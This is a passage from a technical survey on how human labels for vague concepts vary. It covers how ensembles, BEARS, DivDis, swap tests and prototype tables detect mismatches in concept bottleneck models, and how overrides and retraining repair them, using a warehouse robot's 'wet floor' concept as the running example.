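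*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann did not properly separate what a word means from what people can know about it. Experiments also have trouble separating the two. They can measure whether one person gives the same answer twice and whether two people agree, and both matter to anyone who collects labels.

### People who change their own answers

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students to judge whether items belonged to categories, such as "apple" to "fruit". The students judged the same 540 pairs in two sessions. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category. The first group agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, about typical items such as a chair as furniture and about unrelated ones such as a cucumber as furniture. They disagreed about items in between, such as bookends, and often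 changed their own answers about them, up to 22% of the time according to a textbook chapter, *5.2 Nature of Categories*.

The 22% rate of changed answers is far below the 50% expected if students tossed a coin in each session. It would result if every student leaned one way and gave the favoured answer about 87% of the time, since 2 × 0.874 × 0.126 = 0.22. It would also result if 44% of the students tossed coins and the rest never changed their answers. In the first case, repeated questions could uncover the user's leaning, but in the second, some users have none. Two sessions are too few to tell these cases apart.

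Hampton, in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed the same data and found that the chance of a "yes" mostly rose along a curve as items became more typical. Some items departed from the curve, and further data showed that this was partly because unfamiliarity affected how typical people judged an item to be. A robot's user may therefore find a state odd without finding it borderline. Someone who has never seen a floor flooded with milk may think it a strange example of a wet floor but have no doubt that it is wet.

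### Different cut-offs and different criteria

Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, distinguish two ways that people can disagree even when each is consistent. They use "vagueness" for cases where people apply the same criterion with different cut-offs, as when two people think a sport must be strenuous but only one thinks hiking is strenuous enough. They use "ambiguity" for cases where people apply different criteria, as when one person asks whether an activity is strenuous and another asks whether it has rules.

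To separate the two, Verheyen and Storms gave 250 first-year students in Leuven eight categories with 24 items each and fitted a statistical model to the yes/no answers. The model places the items along a line and gives each person a cut-off on it. The further an item lies beyond a person's cut-off, the more likely that person is to say "yes". One ordering of the items should fit all 250 students if they share a criterion; otherwise the model needs several groups of students, each with its own ordering. Verheyen and Storms added groups only when the better fit outweighed a penalty for complexity.

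One ordering was enough to describe the students' answers for fruits, vegetables and furniture. Fish, insects, sports and tools needed two, and sciences needed three. The students split almost evenly over sports, and the two groups ranked darts and hiking in opposite order. They split 79% to 21% over fish. The larger group thought whales were more likely than oysters to be fish, and the smaller group thought the opposite. The two groups' orderings were otherwise similar, with a correlation of 0.91 for sports and 0.73 for fish, so people would rarely notice the difference in ordinary conversation.

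Differences in users' cut-offs are easy to build into an agent, because each user needs only one adjustable number. But if the classifier ranks hiking above darts, changing that number won't reverse the order.

### How many versions of a word people hold

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count the versions of a word's meaning in a population. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each one a target word, the name of either an animal or an American politician. A person given "finch" answered 36 questions twice each, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. People repeated their answer 88% of the time.

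The researchers then grouped people who gave similar sets of answers, using a method that favored fewer groups and allowed for the 12% of answers that changed. They found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Using a method from ecology for estimating how many species a survey has missed, they estimated that the wider population has up to about 50 groups per animal or politician. Two people chosen at random had a 14% to 70% chance of being in the same group for an animal and a 13% to 33% chance for a politician. In a second experiment, 1,000 people said whether adjectives such as "graceful" applied to the same animals and politicians, and their answers formed similar numbers of groups.

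Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50% and was as low as 33% for some words. This measure can't be a simple rate of matching answers, because with two options and about 90 people per word, random pairs would match about half the time if opinion were evenly split and more often otherwise. The figure is therefore hard to compare with the 88%.

The larger difficulty is that these groups associate different things with a word but may still apply it to the same things. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still pick out the same birds as finches. Rane and colleagues make a similar point in *Concept Alignment*. One person may picture a sweet red apple and another a tart green one, and they can still talk about apples without trouble. Rane and colleagues add that people correct misunderstandings as they talk, which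 someone labelling a batch of images usually cannot do.

The most useful result for teaching an agent is that people are poor at judging how many others share their meaning. After every question, participants guessed how many people in 100 would agree with them. They guessed about two-thirds whether the true figure was close to zero or close to 80%. A user who assumes that others share her meaning has little reason to spell it out to a robot or to the people she hires to label the robot's images.

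### When the user labels instead of a crowd

*Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of having someone else do the labelling. Fourteen volunteers each built an image classifier for one concept. Some concepts were fairly objective, such as "pie chart", and others were matters of taste, such as "gourmet tuna". The volunteers received only a name and a short description, and decided for themselves which images counted. The person with "stop sign" included real signs in traffic and excluded drawings, stickers and posters.

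Each volunteer typed a few phrases describing what the concept included and excluded. The system used these phrases to find 100 images for the volunteer to label, then trained a small network on top of a pretrained image-and-text model. In each of five further rounds, the system searched 10 million images for the 100 it was least certain about, the volunteer labeled them, and the system retrained the network. The process took 24 minutes on average and used 600 labels. The finished classifiers scored 16% higher than the pretrained model did when given only the concept's name.

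For comparison, crowd workers labelled images for the same concepts, using instructions in which the volunteers described the difficult cases they had met. On the seven concepts on which the pretrained model did worst, classifiers trained on 600 labels from the user beat those trained on 3,000 labels from the crowd. Random mistakes should largely have cancelled out over so many labels, so the crowd probably meant something consistently different by the words, despite the instructions.

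Each user labeled their own test images, so "better" here means closer to that user's judgments, which is the right standard for a personal classifier. But only one person built each concept, so the study can't show how much users differ. The volunteers spent a median of 1.7 seconds on each image, which is long enough to recognize a pie chart but hardly long enough to judge carefully whether a sandwich is gourmet. Nobody asked them to relabel any images, so hasty and considered answers are mixed together in both the training and the test data.

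### Concepts that change during the labelling

A user may also need to see examples to discover what she means. For *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) interviewed five professional content moderators, who said they refine their definitions by searching for borderline images and thinking about them. The paper also cites Kulesza and others (2014) for the point that even experts label inconsistently as their understanding of a concept develops.

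Wang and colleagues built a system around this habit. For "healthy food", it first proposes narrower concepts to include or exclude, such as fresh fruit and fried fast food. It then shows the user small batches of images, each focused on one question, such as whether a salad with creamy dressing still counts. The user labels the images and can add comments, for example that "a light drizzle" is acceptable. A language model then drafts several revised definitions, and a vision-language model applies each one to the labeled images. The system keeps the definition that best reproduces all the user's labels so far.

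Nine people without moderation experience each spent one 90-minute session with this system and another with an ordinary image search engine, working on a different concept each time. The concepts were healthy food and "paid to play", which covers clickbait images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. At the end of each session they labelled 200 new images, which served as the test set for the F1 scores below.

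| Concept and method | Short description only | Definition expanded by a language model | Definition after the user's session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, new system | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, search engine | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, new system | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, search engine | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The new system improved on the short description by about 0.10 for both concepts, and all nine people preferred it. One participant explained the trouble with searching by hand: "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions". The differences between the two methods are uncertain, though, because each row includes only four or five people.

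The first column of scores is more surprising. A vision-language model working from the short description of healthy food scored 0.48 against one group's labels and 0.82 against the other's. Its precision and recall imply that the first group accepted fewer than half as many images as healthy. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between the participants. The new system may also have changed the first group's concept of healthy food, if spending an hour on examples such as creamy salads and sugary juices made them stricter. The results for paid to play do not support this explanation, since the group with the new system accepted slightly more images there. Labels from before each session would have helped to decide between the two explanations, but the study collected test labels only afterwards.

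When a user's concept changes, her old labels also become unreliable. The system tests each new definition against every label she has given, including those from before she changed her mind. If she accepted creamy salads in the first round and rejected them in the fourth, no definition can match both rounds, and the better her final definition is, the more of her early labels it will contradict.

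### What inconsistent labels do to a concept bottleneck

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much wrong concept labels harm a CBM. They flipped a random share of the yes/no concept labels on the usual bird photographs, then trained the model on the altered data.

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Accuracy on the worst-affected concepts | Species accuracy | Species accuracy once a person corrects every concept |
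|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | – | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 66.5% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 39.6% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Average concept accuracy hides most of the harm because about 23% of the concepts account for nearly all the loss, while accuracy on the others stays near 99%. For most species, the badly affected concepts included the five most important for identifying it. At 40% noise, even correcting every concept by hand did not restore the model's performance, because its final classifier had also learned from the corrupted labels.

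Park and colleagues suggest that flipping labels makes rare concepts harder to learn, and simple arithmetic supports this. If an attribute is present in 5% of images and a fifth of the labels are flipped, 4% of images have a correct "yes" and 19% have a wrong one, so about five out of six "yes" labels are false. With unlimited data the errors would still cancel, since images with the attribute would get a "yes" 80% of the time and the others only 20%, but a few thousand photographs are evidently not enough for this.

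People's inconsistency is different because it is concentrated in borderline cases. Labellers who change their minds about bookends are consistent about chairs. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how an indecisive user would affect a CBM. It is a better guide to the effect of careless labelling, which could be large, since flipping just 10% of the labels reduced species accuracy by 16.6 points.

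### What a person has failed to notice

A person's answer or action can also mislead because the person has overlooked something. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee. She prefers a bakery in a closed courtyard to a fast-food restaurant on the street, but she can only reach the courtyard through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked. She goes to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked concludes that she prefers fast food.

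The usual method for inferring what someone values, *inverse reinforcement learning*, makes the observer's mistake. It looks for the rewards *R* that best explain a path *ζ*, on the assumption that the person plans with an accurate picture *T* of how the world works. Rane and colleagues let the person's picture, *T̃*, be simpler than the truth, and infer both together:

P(*R*, *T̃* | *ζ*) ∝ P(*ζ* | *R*, *T̃*) × P(*R*, *T̃*).

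The test used three small mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some blocks had passable squares, called notches. In the critical case, a simulated person preferred pink but treated every block as solid. In one maze she could reach pink, and she went there. In the other two she could not see a way to pink, so she went to yellow.

An example with invented numbers shows why the two methods give different answers. Suppose people take the goal their plan calls for 95% of the time and slip otherwise, and that each preference and each picture of the maze is equally likely at the start. An observer using the standard method assumes that the person sees the notches. A preference for pink then requires two slips and a preference for yellow only one, so the probability that she prefers pink is 5%. An observer using the joint method allows that she may have missed the notches. She could then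 prefer pink and think the blocks are solid, which requires no slips, and the probability of pink rises to about 90%. In the actual test, the standard method was also confident and wrong, while the joint method was right.

The researchers also showed the paths to 100 people. In the critical case, 70% of them correctly inferred a preference for pink, and in the three easier cases at least 98% inferred the right preference. Their judgements correlated at 0.97 with those of the joint method and at 0.76 with those of the standard one, though each correlation rests on only four cases. The researchers had told participants in the instructions that some people might not pay attention to notches and that everyone goes to their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason this way when someone points out the possibility, but not that they do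 it unprompted.

The joint method had a similar advantage because the researchers built in the one feature a person might overlook, though they acknowledge that real settings have countless such features. The idea still applies directly to labels. A user who labels a camera frame "dry" may have missed a thin film of water at its edge, and an agent that takes the label at face value will learn a boundary she did not intend.

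### Which disagreements more labels can settle

More labels help when the user has a steady answer that the classifier has not learned, but if her answer varies, they only measure how often she gives each answer. If she would call a damp floor wet half the time, 100 independent answers would show that the rate is between about 40% and 60%, and 10,000 would narrow this to between 49% and 51%, but neither estimate would settle whether the robot should cross the floor.

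One way to tell these situations apart is to show the user the same state again after she has had time to forget her first answer, and then a third time with a better view.

| What happens | Likely explanation | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| She repeats her answer, and the classifier differs | The classifier has learned something else | More labels from states of that kind |
| She changes her answer once she sees the state better | She had overlooked something | Clearer images, then new labels |
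| She changes her answer after seeing other examples, and keeps to the new one | Her concept has developed | New labels for the older examples |
| She goes back and forth | She has no settled boundary there | A decision by her |
| Two users are each steady but disagree | They use different cut-offs or criteria | A separate classifier for each, or a decision about whose meaning applies |

People can give consistent answers about an unusual case even if their word had no settled meaning there before they were asked. Someone who meets Waismann's giant cat may decide on the spot whether to call it a cat and stick to that answer afterwards. This makes little difference to the agent, because a choice the user keeps to is as good a target as a meaning she always had. Once she has decided that a damp floor counts as wet, the classifier can be wrong about damp floors, and so can the labels she gave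 before she decided.

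## Tests that find the disagreement

The manager can decide whether a damp floor counts as wet only if someone shows her one. Her robot has stored hundreds of thousands of frames, but she will look at only a few dozen, so an engineer needs a way to find frames where the classifier's label probably differs from the one she would give.

### Comparing classifiers that learned from the same labels

A common method is to train an *ensemble*, a group of classifiers that learn from the same labels but start from different random seeds. The engineer trains five classifiers on the 60 photographs, runs them on the stored frames, and looks for frames where their outputs conflict. This search needs no new labels. If a frame with conflicting outputs has a right answer, at least one classifier is wrong about it.

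A standard formula separates this conflict from uncertainty that every classifier has on its own. Let *p*ₘ be the probability of "yes" from classifier *m*, and let *p̄* be the average over all of them. The entropy

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 for a certain answer and 1 for an even split. Then

conflict = H(*p̄*) − average of the H(*p*ₘ).

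Here is how it works out with two classifiers:

| Frame | First output | Second output | H of the average | Average of the two H | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damp floor, labelled both ways in training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unsigned puddle, one water rule and one sign rule | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Unsigned puddle, two sign rules | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

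The average output is 0.5 in both of the first two rows, but only in the second row have the two classifiers learned different things. The first row also depends on the training labels, because if the manager never labelled a damp floor, nothing pushes the outputs towards 0.5 and both classifiers may be confident.

In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) applied the formula to the probabilities that five separately trained detectors gave for each attribute in the usual bird photographs. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, the five probabilities of grey legs were 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, a conflict of about 0.68 bits. The model classified the bird as a shiny cowbird, another dark species. Across the test photographs, predictions were wrong more often when the detectors' conflicts made the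 species more uncertain (this uncertainty had a rank correlation of −0.46 with being correct). Conflict therefore helps to find errors, at least on ordinary birds.

The third row of the table shows the serious weakness. Suppose each training run has a 5% chance of ending with the water rule. The chance that every run ends with the sign rule is then 77% for five runs and 8% for fifty. If simplicity bias reduces the chance of the water rule to zero, no number of runs will produce it.

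### BEARS

One response is to train the members to differ. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, did this for systems that learn concepts only from correct decisions. The first member trains in the usual way. Each later member is trained to maximise

fit to the right decisions + *γ*₁ × KL(its concepts, the ensemble's average concepts) + *γ*₂ × entropy of its concepts.

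The second term rewards a member for interpreting the concepts differently from the others, and the third rewards it for spreading its probability over several interpretations. The numbers *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ set the strength of these two terms. The system then averages the members' concept probabilities. In the driving example, one member may label every reason to stop as a red light, and another may label every one as a pedestrian. Their average is 50% for each, so the engineer can see that neither concept should be reused in an ambulance. Both members still recognise a green light, so the system stays certain about that concept.

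A single standard network could not give this warning, because it treats the concepts as independent. If it assigns "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 50% each, it also assigns 25% to "neither", the case in which the car goes. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that such a model cannot express uncertainty over certain combinations of concepts.

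Marconato and colleagues measured success by *calibration error*, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident and right 20% of the time has a gap of 70 points. The table shows the error for concepts learned with DeepProbLog.

| Task | DeepProbLog alone | With an ordinary ensemble | With BEARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums like those in training | 69% | 64% | 37% |
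| Other digit sums | 87% | 77% | 38% |
| Driving images | 84% | 79% | 58% |

BEARS makes the system less confident in its wrong concepts but does not correct them. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) later reported concept accuracy of about 43% on the digit task with or without BEARS. However, the uncertainty BEARS reports is useful for choosing what to label. On a task about coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues asked for labels on the objects BEARS was least certain about, and concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 answers. Accuracy levelled off at about 75% when they chose objects at random or by a single model's uncertainty.

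*Moose* (Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh et al., 2026) found that pushing the members apart lowers accuracy when the facts already determine the answer. It added BEARS to a system that learns concepts from a formal vocabulary. In one task, the system learned about pizza toppings from facts such as "not vegetarian", which fits three of the four pizzas. BEARS raised accuracy on the toppings from 84.5% to 87.9%. In a digit task, where the other facts already determined the answer, it lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 89.2%.

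Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, found a larger loss of accuracy. Their system learned the digits 0 to 5 from labels that grouped 1 with 2 and grouped 3, 4 and 5 together. At its strongest diversity setting, BEARS predicted even these merged labels correctly only 68% of the time, compared with over 99% for a single model. Their own method trains one model and averages its output over every exchange of digits that leaves the merged label unchanged. Its calibration error on the ambiguous digits was 1.3%, compared with 10.2% for BEARS at a milder diversity setting. The method has the advantage of being given the exact sets of interchangeable digits, so it suits an engineer who can work out every ambiguity from the rule.

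The 2025 diffusion approach also uses a single model, which can represent dependence between concepts. Its best version had a calibration error of 4.6% on familiar digit sums, compared with 36.8% for BEARS, but it did worse than BEARS on driving images (18.9% compared with 16.0%).

None of this would help the manager much. BEARS searches for different readings of the training images, but she has directly labelled whether the word applies in each of hers. A water detector and a sign detector give the same answers on all 60 photographs, so the second term has no difference to reward.

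### Diversify and Disambiguate

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, look for differences in a second, unlabelled set of images from the place where the classifier will work. The method, DivDis, has two stages:

1. A network with one shared body and two output "heads" trains on the labelled images until both heads fit the labels. On the unlabelled images, a penalty discourages each head's answers from revealing the other's. Another term can stop a head from giving nearly the same answer everywhere.
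2. The user labels a few of the unlabelled images on which the heads differ most, and the engineer keeps the head that matches her better.

The penalty is the *mutual information* between the heads, the number of bits you learn about one head's answer from the other's. Rewarding opposite answers would not work, because a head that outputs "no" whenever the other outputs "yes" relies on the same feature.

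In their main test, every waterbird in the labelled photographs had water behind it and every landbird had land. The researchers scored each method on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. An ordinary ensemble of two networks got 34.8%. Using labels to pick the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%, so apparently neither had learned to ignore the background. DivDis got 82.4%. With labels for four photographs from the unlabelled set, it also beat two methods that retrained a network on 128 such labels. But on a standard test with photographs of faces, DivDis scored 55% on the worst group, while a method whose settings the researchers had tuned with labels for that group scored 81%.

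A person may be able to choose between the heads without any labels from the new setting. In another test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a vehicle, and in training a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. Saliency maps showed that one head used the digit and the other the vehicle. Someone who knows that the word refers to vehicles can pick the right head from one familiar image. (Such maps were much less clear for the bird attributes that Margeloiu and colleagues studied.)

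DivDis needs unlabelled images in which the two cues often disagree, which is a serious restriction when the state is rare. Suppose half the frames in the robot's archive show wet floor, and 0.5% of all frames show wet floor without a sign. The mutual information between a perfect water detector and a perfect sign detector is then 0.96 bits, close to the maximum of 1. Training would penalise this pair of heads, which is the pair the manager needs, and might instead produce a sign detector and a detector for some irrelevant tile pattern. Adding an equal number of frames from the night shift, 40% of which show water without a sign, would lower the mutual information to 0.36 bits. The engineer therefore has to know roughly where to find the unusual frames before the method can identify how they differ.

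### Swapping the parts of two models

In a jointly trained concept bottleneck model (CBM), leakage can turn the concept scores into a code specific to that model's detector and decision head. The score named "red", for example, can carry information about shape. The swap test of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez is designed to detect such codes. An engineer trains several CBMs separately with the same list of concepts, connects the detector of one to the decision head of another, and measures how much the accuracy of the final answers falls. If "red" means the same thing in both models, accuracy should fall only slightly.

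They tried this on bird photographs and on artificial pictures of coloured shapes with five possible answers, so guessing scores 20%. For the shapes they also varied *λ*, the weight that training gives to the concept labels.

| Pictures | Weight of concept labels | Accuracy with own head | Accuracy with another model's head | Concept scores that match the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1 | 70.7% | 70.2% | 95.7% |
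| Shapes | 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Shapes | 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| Shapes | 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

With weak concept supervision, each model solves the task almost perfectly, although its concept scores are about as accurate as random guessing. The swap reveals this without concept labels for the test pictures. With those labels, an engineer can check more directly by feeding the true concept values to the head, as Koh and colleagues did with x-rays. Doing this for the shapes at the lowest weight reduced accuracy to 23.3%.

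The bird classifiers pass easily and also pass a further check. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the concepts before passing them to the head, accuracy dropped to about 0.5%, the level of guessing among 200 species. The heads therefore use which concepts are present, not just how many.

Yet a similar CBM missed about two-thirds of the replaced attributes in SUB, the set of altered birds. The two results come from different models, and Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested theirs only on ordinary photographs. But both kinds of model learned the same attributes from the same photographs, and the findings don't contradict each other. If five detectors all identify a blue jay and infer a blue crown from the species, every head can use their scores in the same way, and swapping them doesn't reduce accuracy. All five will also be wrong about a blue jay with a yellow crown. Similarly,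 five robots that had all learned the sign rule could exchange detectors without any change in behaviour. The swap test measures whether detectors agree with each other, and a high score is hardly evidence that they agree with the user when they all learned from the same skewed examples.

### Letting a person see what the word picks out

An engineer could also show the user what the classifier treats as an example of her word. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, build a CBM around a table that makes this possible. Each row pairs a small picture, called a *prototype*, with the concepts the model attaches to it, such as a lock of hair with "blond" and "wavy".

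To classify an image, the model cuts it into parts, compares each part with the prototypes, and gives it the concepts of the prototypes it most resembles. "Blue" then means "looks like any of these pictures". Halfway through training, the method replaces each prototype with the real image part closest to it, so the user sees real examples. The model computes its internal description of each prototype from the picture alone, so the description can't contain anything the picture lacks.

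This reduces accuracy only slightly. Concept accuracy was the same as an ordinary CBM's on coloured digits (99.2%), nearly the same on birds (90.0% against 89.9%) and lower on faces (78.5% against 81.3%). To test whether the table helps with errors, the researchers mislabelled 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s. Some rows then paired a picture of one digit with the name of another. Deleting those rows raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%. The researchers did not test how reliably people notice wrong rows, and a picture of a 4 labelled "8" is an especially easy error to notice.

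The manager's case would be harder, and the outcome would depend on how the model divides the frame into parts. If the yellow sign is its own part, the table will show a sign with the label "wet floor", and she will see the mistake at once. If the sign and the puddle are in the same part, the row will look correct, because the floor in the picture is wet. The bird version always has this problem, since it treats the whole photograph as one part. A row that pairs a blue jay with the label "blue crown" is correct whether the model uses the crown or the rest of the bird.

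Missing rows are even harder to notice. The prototypes come from the training images, so no row shows a puddle without a sign, and the model will match such a puddle to the prototype its network rates most similar, perhaps shiny dry tile. The table is also long. The models had 30 prototypes for digits, 120 for faces and 350 for birds. More prototypes improve accuracy but give the user more to read.

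### Costs and blind spots

| Test | Extra computing | New human effort | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | One training run per member | None to find conflicts, a few labels to settle them | Errors that all members share |
| BEARS | Usually 5 to 10 training runs | None to find conflicts, a few labels to settle them | Misleading cues that fit direct labels of the concept |
| DivDis | About twice the work per training step | Usually 16 labels, sometimes one | States that are absent or very rare in the unlabelled images |
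| Swap test | At least two training runs | None | Errors that all detectors share |
| Prototype table | A specially designed model | Reading 30 to 350 rows | Kinds of state with no row, and cues inside the same image part |

An engineer who already has several trained models can run the ensemble and swap tests with little extra work, and a failure on either is worth acting on. A pass is much less informative, because both tests compare models that probably have the same bias. DivDis and the prototype table draw on the user's own judgement, so they are better suited to finding a sign rule. The check that Luo and colleagues run before training a robot also draws on that judgement, but only for a failure that the engineer already has in mind.

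The robot has never entered the loading bay, so there are no frames from it on which classifiers could conflict and no pictures of it to put in a table. Someone would have to photograph the oil on the bay's concrete floor, or create a picture of it as Bader and colleagues did with their birds, and then ask the manager what she would call it.

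## Repairs and how well they work

Suppose the manager looks at a picture of the oil in the loading bay and says it counts as wet floor, but the classifier has labeled it as not wet floor. The quickest repair is to change that one answer by hand. An engineer could also remove the cue that misled the classifier and retrain it, let the system adapt to its new surroundings, or make the robot cautious wherever the manager's labels give no guidance.

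### Overriding a concept while the robot runs

When a person corrects a score in a concept bottleneck model (CBM), leakage can cause the model to make a wrong decision even though the new value is right. Suppose the robot should mop up water but call the caretaker for oil, and "wet floor" is its only concept.

| Frame | Is it wet floor? | Concept score | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | No | 0.05 | Drive on |
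| Water | Yes | 0.97 | Mop |
| Oil | Yes | 0.75 | Call the caretaker |

Joint training could produce these scores because the gap between 0.97 and 0.75 lets the final classifier distinguish water from oil. With a cut-off at 0.5, the concept is always correct. Suppose the robot then encounters oil in poor light and scores it 0.30. The manager correctly changes the score to 1, but the final classifier treats that as water, and the robot mops the oil across the floor.

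*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the scores give about the right answer beyond what the plain yes/no concepts give:

leakage = H(answer | concepts) − H(answer | concepts and scores).

If half the frames are dry and the rest are split evenly between water and oil, the concept alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty in the wet frames and none in the dry ones, or 0.5 bits on average. The score removes all of this uncertainty, so the leakage is 0.5 bits per frame.

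Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, described an extreme case. A model with the concepts "4" and "5" had to classify digits as odd or even, but its data contained no 4s or 5s. The correct value of both concepts was therefore always "no", which gives no information about whether a digit is odd or even, yet the model's concept scores helped to predict the answer.

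Rounding every score to yes or no reduces leakage but does not stop all of it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes/no concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about images of digits. Rounding also removes useful detail, so the robot in the example could no longer tell water from oil without a second concept. Havasi and colleagues (2022) worked on models with yes/no concepts, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls "hard". They also let the prediction of one concept depend on others and added a side channel for information that the concepts lack. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that hard models leak little but start from lower accuracy, and improve slowly when a person corrects only a few concepts.

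An engineer can test for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels carry no information about the images, so a model that depends on the concepts' meaning should do no better than chance. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), label-free models, which learn their concepts without human concept labels, leaked strongly.

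### Overrides on unfamiliar images

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) found that overrides can work worst when the robot meets something unfamiliar, which is also when a person is most likely to be needed. This problem affects models that let information bypass the concepts. One is the concept embedding model, which did best of the bottleneck models on SUB's altered birds. It computes its "present" and "absent" numbers for each concept from the image, so they can carry information missing from the concepts. This helps when the concept list is incomplete.

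An override only switches the model from one set of numbers to the other. An unfamiliar image makes both sets unfamiliar, so the final classifier receives unfamiliar inputs even after a person has corrected every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*. They added random specks to test images and corrected every concept. An ordinary CBM was then as accurate on the speckled images as on clean ones, because each override sets a score to a fixed number regardless of the image. The concept embedding model remained significantly less accurate on the speckled images.

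Their own model, MixCEM, lets the extra information through only when it is confident about the concept:

representation = fixed part + (1 − H(*p*)) × image-dependent part,

where *p* is the predicted probability of the concept and H is the entropy in bits. At *p* = 0.99, 92% of the image-dependent part gets through. At 0.7 only 12% does, and at 0.5 nothing does. Training also drops the image-dependent part at random and rewards correct answers based on the fixed parts and the true concepts alone.

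The table gives species accuracy before any override.

| Bird photographs | Ordinary CBM | Concept embedding model | MixCEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the usual concepts | 71.0% | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| A quarter of the concepts | 56.5% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| A quarter of the concepts, 5% of pixels corrupted | – | 24.1% | 29.7% |

MixCEM thus keeps the benefit of the bypass on clean images, but its advantage is larger after overrides on speckled images. On a set of animal photographs with only a tenth of the usual concepts, it beat the concept embedding model by up to about 48%. It didn't always recover the full accuracy it had on clean images, though, and a person can't override a concept if they can't recognise it in the image either.

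MixCEM's gate depends on the model being unsure when it is wrong. Specks made the concept predictions much less certain, but a puddle with no sign might not. If a sign detector gives the puddle a 2% chance of being wet, the entropy is 0.14 bits and the gate lets 86% of the image-dependent part through.

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to rely on uncertainty as a warning. In one of the three CBMs tested, the most severe image corruption changed the top-ranked concept in 91% of photographs, but the entropy of the concept scores changed by less than 0.001. That entropy measures how spread out the scores are across all the concepts, so the result isn't a direct test of MixCEM.

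### Removing a cue and training again

An override corrects one frame, and the classifier will make the same mistake at the next puddle. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, instead have a person identify concepts that the model should not use, such as "forest" for recognising a landbird. Their method, CBDebug, then works as follows:

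1. It scores every training photograph for the unwanted concepts, which gives an estimate of how much of each cue the photograph contains.
2. It makes a copy of these scores with the class labels shuffled, so that cue and class are unrelated. A small classifier learns to tell the copy from the original. If it gives a photograph probability *η* of coming from the copy, that photograph gets the weight *η*/(1 − *η*).
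3. It adds unwanted cues to photographs with low weights but keeps their labels. For example, it may blend bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water.
4. It retrains the model on the weighted and altered photographs.

In one user's session, 1,057 photographs of waterbirds over water received an average weight of 0.6, and 56 of waterbirds over land received an average of 7.1. In total, the 56 counted for nearly two-thirds as much as the 1,057.

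Six computer science graduate students each marked unwanted concepts for two kinds of model, one that shows its concepts as small patches of training pictures and one that shows them as words. For the model that uses words, the researchers also tried feedback from a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo. The table shows accuracy on the worst group, such as landbirds over water.

| Concepts and task | Feedback from | Original model | Concepts removed | Removed, ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
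|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches, birds | People | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Patches, cats and dogs | People | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Words, birds | People | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Words, birds | Language model | 25.8% | 2.5% | 38.0% | 58.3% |
| Words, cats and dogs | People | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |
| Words, cats and dogs | Language model | 84.5% | 79.6% | 83.0% | 87.5% |
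| Words, hair colour | Language model | 8.7% | 6.5% | 22.2% | 51.3% |

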